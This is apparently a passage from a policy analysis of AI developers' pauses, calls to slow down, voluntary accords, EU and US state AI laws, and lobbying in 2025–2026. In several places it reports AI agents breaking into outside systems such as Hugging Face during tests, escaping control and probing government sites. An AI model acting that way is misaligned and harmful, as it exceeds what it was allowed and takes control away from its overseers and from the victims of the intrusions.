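While OpenAI was pausing on its own, developers were asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone. In early June, Anthropic set out demanding conditions under which several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). As in February, Anthropic argued against pausing alone. A few days earlier, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

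On June 10, Amodei also asked for mandatory testing and a law letting the government block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

The next call came on July 28 in a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). They accepted that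 no developer could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within weeks, OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own.

The calls grew more urgent in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd", and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). On September 9, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had not supported before, and attributed its change of position to the recent jump in its models' capabilities.

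Three days later, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The drug companies asked for much the same thing in 1993 so that they could enforce their promises on prices.

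Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the developers could in theory slow down at any time, yet their proposals depended on cooperation and partly on regulation. The calls to slow down are much weaker evidence of motive than the pauses, because a promise to slow down if every competitor does the same commits a company to nothing until they all agree. Some critics thought the companies were courting investors before their share listings and preparing for the midterms, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). But OpenAI postponed its listing beyond 2026, citing its safety work, which weakens the claim about investors.

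The calls are also hard to explain as attempts to prevent a law, since several included requests for one. They make more sense if developers believed that slowing down was wise but that doing it alone would put them too far behind competitors. OpenAI made that argument again when it proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, as described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not settle where the first limit should be.

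### The White House accord of September 29

Two weeks after rejecting new guardrails, Trump invited the companies' leaders to lunch at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a 308-word voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Associated Press called it a safety pact, while Trump called it "almost a constitution" for "Super Intelligence", his administration's new term for AI.

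The accord has four points, which Duball summarises under three subjects:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and gives its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems.
- **Outside audits.** Independent assessors evaluate the company against broad requirements.
- **Board review.** An independent committee of the board examines internal reports on how the controls are progressing.

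The White House announced no penalties for breaking the accord and did not explain how the companies should carry out the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it only "a start".

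The accord resembles the voluntary agreements in Segerson and Miceli's model, except that no regulator would have sought a law if the talks had failed. If it was meant to head off anything, it was more likely action by Congress, with the midterms five weeks away. It suited that purpose because all five leading American developers signed, and full participation had mattered more than ambition in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. After the Commerce letter in June, refusing the president's invitation would also have been risky.

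### Whether the threat or the incidents brought effort back

OpenAI's pauses look more like a response to the incidents than to the renewed threat of regulation. If the threat had revived voluntary effort, the change should have started soon after the Commerce letter of June 12. A revival caused by the incidents should have started in July, mainly at OpenAI, and dealt with whatever had gone wrong. Between the letter and the break-in, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request but announced no pause in training. After the break-in, it stopped work quickly and spent heavily on isolating and monitoring its research models. However, the letter and the break-in were only about a month apart, and OpenAI could have been preparing changes privately during that time.

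Anthropic faced the same federal government as OpenAI, and its agents also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. TechSpot counts three victims and says the agents escaped, while Axios reports that Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake. But on August 14, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. A threat common to both companies can't explain why only OpenAI paused that month. The larger scale of OpenAI's break-in and the results of Astra's tests can explain the difference, although the Senate investigation also put OpenAI under more political pressure than Anthropic.

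The more basic difficulty, as that investigation suggests, is that the break-in made regulation more likely and the danger more obvious at the same time. On September 4, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called models' recent behaviour a "warning shot" and urged developers to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). From July onwards, companies would have done many of the same things whether they feared their own models or legislators. Anthropic's six-week delay in November fits either explanation, since it followed both the midterms and the company's announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research.

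The September pause is the best chance to tell whether OpenAI was responding to danger or to political pressure. OpenAI's dates imply that it stopped work on September 20, before the public knew about the escape. If so, it acted on the danger before any political reaction to the incident. But the Associated Press report carried in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* puts the decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI admitted that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, which would make the pause look more like damage control. TechSpot places only the announcement on September 25, which is compatible with OpenAI's account. OpenAI's dates are therefore plausible, but they come from the company whose motives are in question.

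## The EU AI Act and US state laws: threats that persisted

The federal retreat of 2025 removed only part of the legal pressure on frontier developers. They still sold their models in the European Union, which had passed an AI law in 2024, and most of them were based in California, which passed one in September 2025. On the whole, the practices that these laws require survived the retreat better than those that no law requires, as we would expect if legal pressure drives safety effort. But legislators had mostly written the leading developers' existing practices into law, so it is hard to tell how much of the effort the laws caused.

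### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. All of these developers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists four of these stricter duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting it from attackers.

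Because the Act gives few details, the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act either way. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, while developers that refuse have to convince officials by other means.

The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The developer writes a safety framework, gives it to the EU's AI Office, and takes each model through four steps:

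1. It lists the risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation.
2. It tests the model for each risk, normally with outside evaluators.
3. It compares the results with limits it set in advance and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
4. It reports all this to the AI Office when it releases the model.

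After release, the developer has two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

The third step is the nearest thing in these laws to a pause commitment, but each developer sets its own limits, so one that doesn't want to stop can set them high. The rule on outside evaluators also has gaps. According to CSIS, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable experts. Industry complained that even this rule went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical safeguards, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

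### Who signed the Code, and what the EU postponed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The leading American developers thus accepted detailed safety duties towards European officials half a year into the federal retreat. A developer that had lost all interest in safety once Washington did would have followed Meta. But signing was only partly voluntary, since the Act's duties applied from August 2, 2025 to signatories and non-signatories alike. (Models already on the market have until August 2027.)

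The Commission's power to fine developers began a year later, on August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion, enough to influence product decisions.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI built into medical devices. The amendment also added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

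The threat of European regulation rose for frontier developers in the summer of 2026, because fines became possible within a week of the amendment. The delays mostly gave more time to companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, so someone who measured the threat by counting delays would wrongly conclude that it fell for frontier developers.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than Europe. Besides the safety plans and liability described earlier, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities, and outside auditors would also have had duties. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. For a first violation that caused serious harm, a court could have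 fined a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Eight California members of Congress intervened while the state was considering the bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards to models based on their size without adequately considering whether they were used in risky settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). He then asked a group of experts to report on what the state should do instead.

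Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, used that report to rework a smaller bill, SB 53. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* dates the change to July 9, 2025. Legislators then weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made developers' assessments of internal models confidential, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also added a requirement for outside audits in July and removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

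The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days
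- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
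- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who warn officials about such a risk.

CSIS cites public estimates that put only three models above the 10²⁶ threshold by May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI. The real number is probably higher, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. Anthropic, which has no model in that count, published a separate framework in December 2025 explaining how it would comply.

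SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. The developer has to describe how it sets danger thresholds, for instance, but can set them wherever it likes. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, the bill does not set particular standards for what developers disclose.

### Did voluntary effort head off a tougher law?

In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice. It concluded that the state should make reporting compulsory because not every developer was reporting enough.

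Voluntary AI safety effort gave legislators a template, whereas in the pollution models voluntary effort gives the public less reason to seek a law. The AI case is closer to Dana and Nadler's finding that a company's announcement of a new practice can increase support for requiring it of everyone.

Voluntary effort might still have prevented stricter laws. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law, and no later bill in its comparison includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. This outcome suited developers that cared mainly about avoiding liability and forced shutdowns. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence that safety work produced it. He objected to the bill's design, and nothing in his objection suggests that he thought developers had made a law unnecessary. Industry opposition is at least as good an explanation.

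### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to CSIS, the bill lost its requirement for outside audits after fierce opposition, and it also lost its protection for whistleblowers.

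Illinois went further in 2026 by approving SB 315, which requires outside audits. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills at earlier stages. The federal threat had fallen in 2025 and early 2026, but the threat from the states was growing for most of that time, which makes it hard to treat the period simply as one of low threat.

| Law | Status | Duties begin | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
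| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law since 2024 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | 10% of the cost of training computing power for a first violation |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

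The penalties in the two state laws are small for frontier developers. A developer could pay SB 53's maximum many times over with little effect on its finances, so the law's influence depends more on publicity and on how reluctant executives are to break any law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation before SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later.

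Supporters of federal preemption tried again in November, proposing to add it to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose this (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)), and the bill passed without preemption.

Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a light national law that would displace existing and future state ones. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also displace some state laws temporarily, but by early December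 2026 Congress had not passed it or any other bill that would displace state AI laws.

Companies may have discounted the state laws while these attempts were under way. A developer that expected in June 2025 that the ten-year ban would pass had little reason to prepare for SB 53. The Senate vote proved that expectation wrong. The episode lasted about seven weeks, too short to show up in scorecards published twice a year.

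Even a modest threat of state regulation may have mattered, since the first few percentage points of probability of regulation have the largest effect in the worked example of bargaining with a regulator. The federal retreat never brought the total threat close to zero, so it was a weaker test of the threat's effect than it looks.

### What the laws require and what developers kept

Comparing individual practices is more informative than comparing years. The table lists the requirements of the European Code and SB 53 alongside the changes described in earlier sections.

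| Practice | European Code | SB 53 | What developers did from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Meta and xAI published their first; others expanded theirs |
| Report on dangerous-capability tests for each new model | Required, to the AI Office | Required, in public | The leaders continued; Meta and xAI reported more |
| Managing risk from models used internally | Partly required | Required | Google DeepMind and OpenAI added it |
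| Assessing manipulation | Required | Not required | Google DeepMind added it; OpenAI removed it from its main framework |
| Outside testing or review | Required, with exceptions | Only disclosure of its extent | Meta added outside tests; Anthropic added review of some risk reports |
| Human uplift trials | One option among several | Not required | Reviewers found none for the models they examined in July 2026 |
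| General promise to pause | Only if risk exceeds the developer's own limit | Not required | Anthropic dropped it; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs |

The upper rows mostly show growth and the bottom two show decline, as the theory predicts. The Future of Life Institute noticed that frameworks grew fuller as legal deadlines approached, but added that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. SB 53 lets a developer leave out the thresholds and the audits if it describes what it does instead.

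Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is probably the best example of European influence. Its main additions cover manipulation, misalignment and how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code calls for all three, and the Act's duties had begun seven weeks earlier. Rising capability can explain the attention to misalignment, but it is a weaker explanation for why manipulation was added then.

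OpenAI's case complicates this. That April, three months before the final text of the Code appeared, it stopped treating manipulation as a critical risk in its own framework. It then signed the same Code, which required it to assess manipulation for Europe anyway. It later described how it meets European and Californian rules in a separate document, so its main framework could still reflect the company's own view of what matters.

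A revision Anthropic made on July 8, 2026 also fits. The company began giving public notice of what it redacts from its risk reports and stopped promising most of its staff access to the unredacted versions. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish to comply with the law, but it doesn't entitle staff to read the full text. But the law had already been in force for six months, and Anthropic may have made the change for other reasons.

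Cost is the main confounder. Legislators tended to require measures that developers had already accepted, and developers had accepted them partly because they were cheap. Developers who ignored the law and kept whatever was cheap would therefore produce the same table.

A few cases help to separate the two explanations. Anthropic stopped letting staff read an unredacted report, which costs almost nothing. It also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, which would have taken work but would not have seriously hurt its business. The law required neither, so low cost alone was not enough to preserve them. Outside testing costs more, and it held up fairly well where Europe requires it. But neither law sets a level for the costly monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-in at Hugging Face. The law therefore seems to have some effect beyond cost, though there are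 few cases and each has another possible explanation.

### When a threat becomes a law

Much of this effort stopped being voluntary. Until SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, it was a threat that a developer might have hoped to stop or soften. For the next three months it was law but not yet in effect, so work on a framework was early compliance. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a framework. The same document can therefore count as voluntary effort in August 2025 but not in February 2026.

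The survival of these practices therefore shows only that companies tend to do what laws require, which few people doubted. The theory is that companies act to prevent a law, so only effort made while the law was still uncertain can support it. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, five months before Wiener expanded SB 53, so that bill cannot have prompted them. The European Act is a more likely cause because it had already passed and its duties were six months away, but in that case the two companies were preparing for a law rather than trying to prevent one.

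SB 53 may even have discouraged developers from making some promises. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack). California's unfair competition law already covered misleading promises, but SB 53 penalises the breach itself, which gives developers another legal reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

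The case for connecting the two events is weak. Anthropic gave other reasons, a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the cost of a pause, and the company had already put its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI later split its commitments in a similar way. If the practice spreads, developers will presumably put their more ambitious promises in the document they can rewrite at will rather than the one a court can enforce.

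### Enforcement so far

SB 53 failed its most prominent test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. An incident generally counts only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materialises, and this break-in exposed data but injured nobody. The one exception is for a model that deceives its developer to escape control, and even then the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

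OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. The disclosure counts as voluntary effort, and it came a few weeks after the threat of federal regulation had partly returned. It is not very strong evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself and told OpenAI about it, so OpenAI could have hidden the incident only if Hugging Face had also kept quiet.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to close the gap in the law by extending it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and strengthen security throughout a model's development. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

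On September 9, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors. One will bar unregistered auditors from conducting certain AI audits starting in 2029. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association warned that they would leave California with a separate auditing regime. Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still describes SB 53 as only a first step, useful mainly for generating evidence for later policy.

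On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that long predate frontier AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

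The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring while failing to follow its internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If these figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents while publishing more about its safety work than ever before.

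An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this account, saying that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

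The state wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. Even a thousand violations each would cost them only $5 million in total. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, would matter much more.

The suit shows that the federal retreat left a good deal of legal risk in place. No president can revoke California's unfair competition law, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. The suit also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they promise. A company that claims to have strict controls but doesn't can be sued for deception, even if no AI law required the controls. Some developers may respond by improving their controls, and others by making fewer claims about them.

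California's ability to catch such failures is still limited. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Officials have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. In this case they had an unusually visible attack to start from. By early December 2026, the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, so the record there is too short to judge.

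### Mistral, Meta and the Chinese developers

Mistral's record suggests that strict law is not enough to produce safety effort. The company is based in France and signed the whole Code, but it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The Act's duties had applied for ten months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework and said its leadership consistently downplayed the risks of frontier AI.

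Part of this may reflect what outsiders can see. The Code has developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and they may have to publish only summaries, whereas the institute gives credit mainly for public evidence. A company could in principle satisfy the AI Office and still look negligent to the institute's reviewers. But the institute also faulted Mistral for weak results on safety benchmarks, which confidentiality cannot explain because they measure how a model behaves. Fines were also two months away when the institute stopped collecting evidence. If Mistral improves markedly in the next edition, that will be some evidence that penalties affect safety effort and that signing the Code does not.

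Meta's case also suggests that signing the Code is a poor guide to what a company will do. Meta refused to sign, then published a more detailed framework and was the only one of the five American developers to improve in the index.

China's developers face binding rules at home and do little beyond them. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. Its reviewers said it was "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance to address the dangers of highly advanced AI. The theory predicts roughly this behavior when a law is certain, because a company has no reason to volunteer effort to prevent a rule that already exists. But companies that don't consider the risk serious would probably behave the same way.

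Differences among American developers are even harder to explain by law. Anthropic and xAI are both subject to the European Act, and both signed the safety chapter of the Code. California's law makes no distinction between them. Yet in July 2026 their scores were much further apart than xAI's was from that of any of the Chinese companies.

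## Lobbying and political spending as a substitute for safety effort

A company that faces a possible law can behave well enough that legislators lose interest, or it can try to influence legislators and voters directly. Lobbying is often cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost a developer $500 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. If $20 million of safety work lowers that chance to 35 per cent, it saves $25 million on average. If $20 million of lobbying lowers it to 30 per cent, it saves $50 million. The developer will lobby first, and will add the safety work only if it would still save more than it costs.

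If the law has only a 4 per cent chance of passing, neither lobbying nor safety work is worth paying for, because removing the threat would save just $20 million. So a weaker threat should reduce both. The two are substitutes in that, under the same threat, a company with good access to politicians will do less safety work than one without it.

But lobbying can also win federal preemption, which safety work cannot. Preemption would remove the threat of state laws for years, and it is easier to get from a friendly government. Lobbying could therefore have risen during the federal retreat even though the threat of federal regulation had fallen.

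### What developers spend on lobbying

| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1 million | $3.53 million |

The first two years' figures come from Tech Edition (2025), and those for 2025 from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures are Financial Times totals cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. (Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives a lower figure for Anthropic in 2023, $210,000.)

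OpenAI's lobbying spending grew almost sevenfold in 2024, when the threat of regulation was high, and Anthropic's grew more than fourfold in 2025, when the federal threat was low. Both companies were building their Washington operations almost from nothing, so their spending would probably have grown under any government.

Lobbying spending has changed much less at older companies. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly its usual amount. However, both companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy and trade, so a shift towards AI could leave their totals unchanged.

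The fight over the ten-year ban on state AI laws also had little visible effect on total spending. Minkin (2025), writing for Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eight large technology companies spent a record $36 million in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the ban. Issue One later put eight such companies' spending for the whole year at $71 million, so spending continued at almost the same pace after the Senate rejected the ban.

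Lobbying spending rose with the threat of regulation in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 23 per cent more in the third quarter than in the second, and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The growth rates are safer to use than the dollar amounts because the sources disagree on the amounts. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to $4.4 million.

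These totals don't separate lobbying for a rule from lobbying against it. Anthropic's lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic had reason to want relief from export controls, which officials had just used against it, while it was asking for stricter AI safety standards.

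The sums are also too small to have crowded out safety work. Assuming roughly $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million, about what it spent on lobbying in half a year. If lobbying reduced safety effort, it did so by making that effort seem less necessary.

### What companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on the main American proposals.

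| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| SB 53 | Opposed it; in 2026, asked California to strengthen it | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act | Expressed support when Hochul signed it, and called for a federal law | The same |
| European Code | Signed | Signed |
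| Federal preemption | Asked for it in March 2025 | Opposed the ten-year ban on state laws |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Google asked for federal preemption in its advice on the AI Action Plan, and Meta refused to sign the European Code. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI of pushing for "blanket" preemption.

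OpenAI twice offered voluntary measures in exchange for relief from binding ones. In its March 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, it proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government on security and in return be exempt from state rules for frontier models. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

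These offers resemble the bargains in Segerson and Miceli's model, except that the company proposed the terms. They show that state bills gave OpenAI a reason to advertise its voluntary work. They are weaker evidence that the bills made OpenAI do more of that work, since it had already signed the Code, and its testing agreement with a federal agency dated from 2024. California would have given up a rule in return for commitments that were already in place.

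The companies say they object to a patchwork of state laws, not to safety rules as such. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) declares support for "thoughtful regulation", strong safety standards and rigorous testing of powerful systems. The complaint about a patchwork has some merit. For example, New York and California set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents, and a developer that sells one model nationwide has to meet both.

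A company with only that objection should want a federal standard at least as protective as the state laws it replaces. The ban the House passed in May 2025 contained no such standard, and OpenAI's March 2025 proposal would have replaced state requirements with a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, which fits its account much better. But by then its agents had broken into Hugging Face and the midterms were two months away, so a company that simply wanted the mildest law available might have asked for the same thing.

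### Leading the Future

The largest attempt to change the politics of AI regulation began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started with more than $100 million and planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). It wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws.

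Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised a total of $50 million (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The investors Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, and Joe Lonsdale, who has mostly backed Republicans, also contributed (Brennan Center, 2025).

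The strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding allies and punishing candidates who favoured regulation (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Such a campaign can work without changing anyone's mind about AI, as long as legislators fear becoming the next target. One of the network's ads in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

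Its main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing, spent even more to support him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores's defeat may still have discouraged other legislators from pursuing AI bills.

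By October the network was losing donors' support. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that its main super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter. An aide said Conway regretted donating. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and that the episode had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

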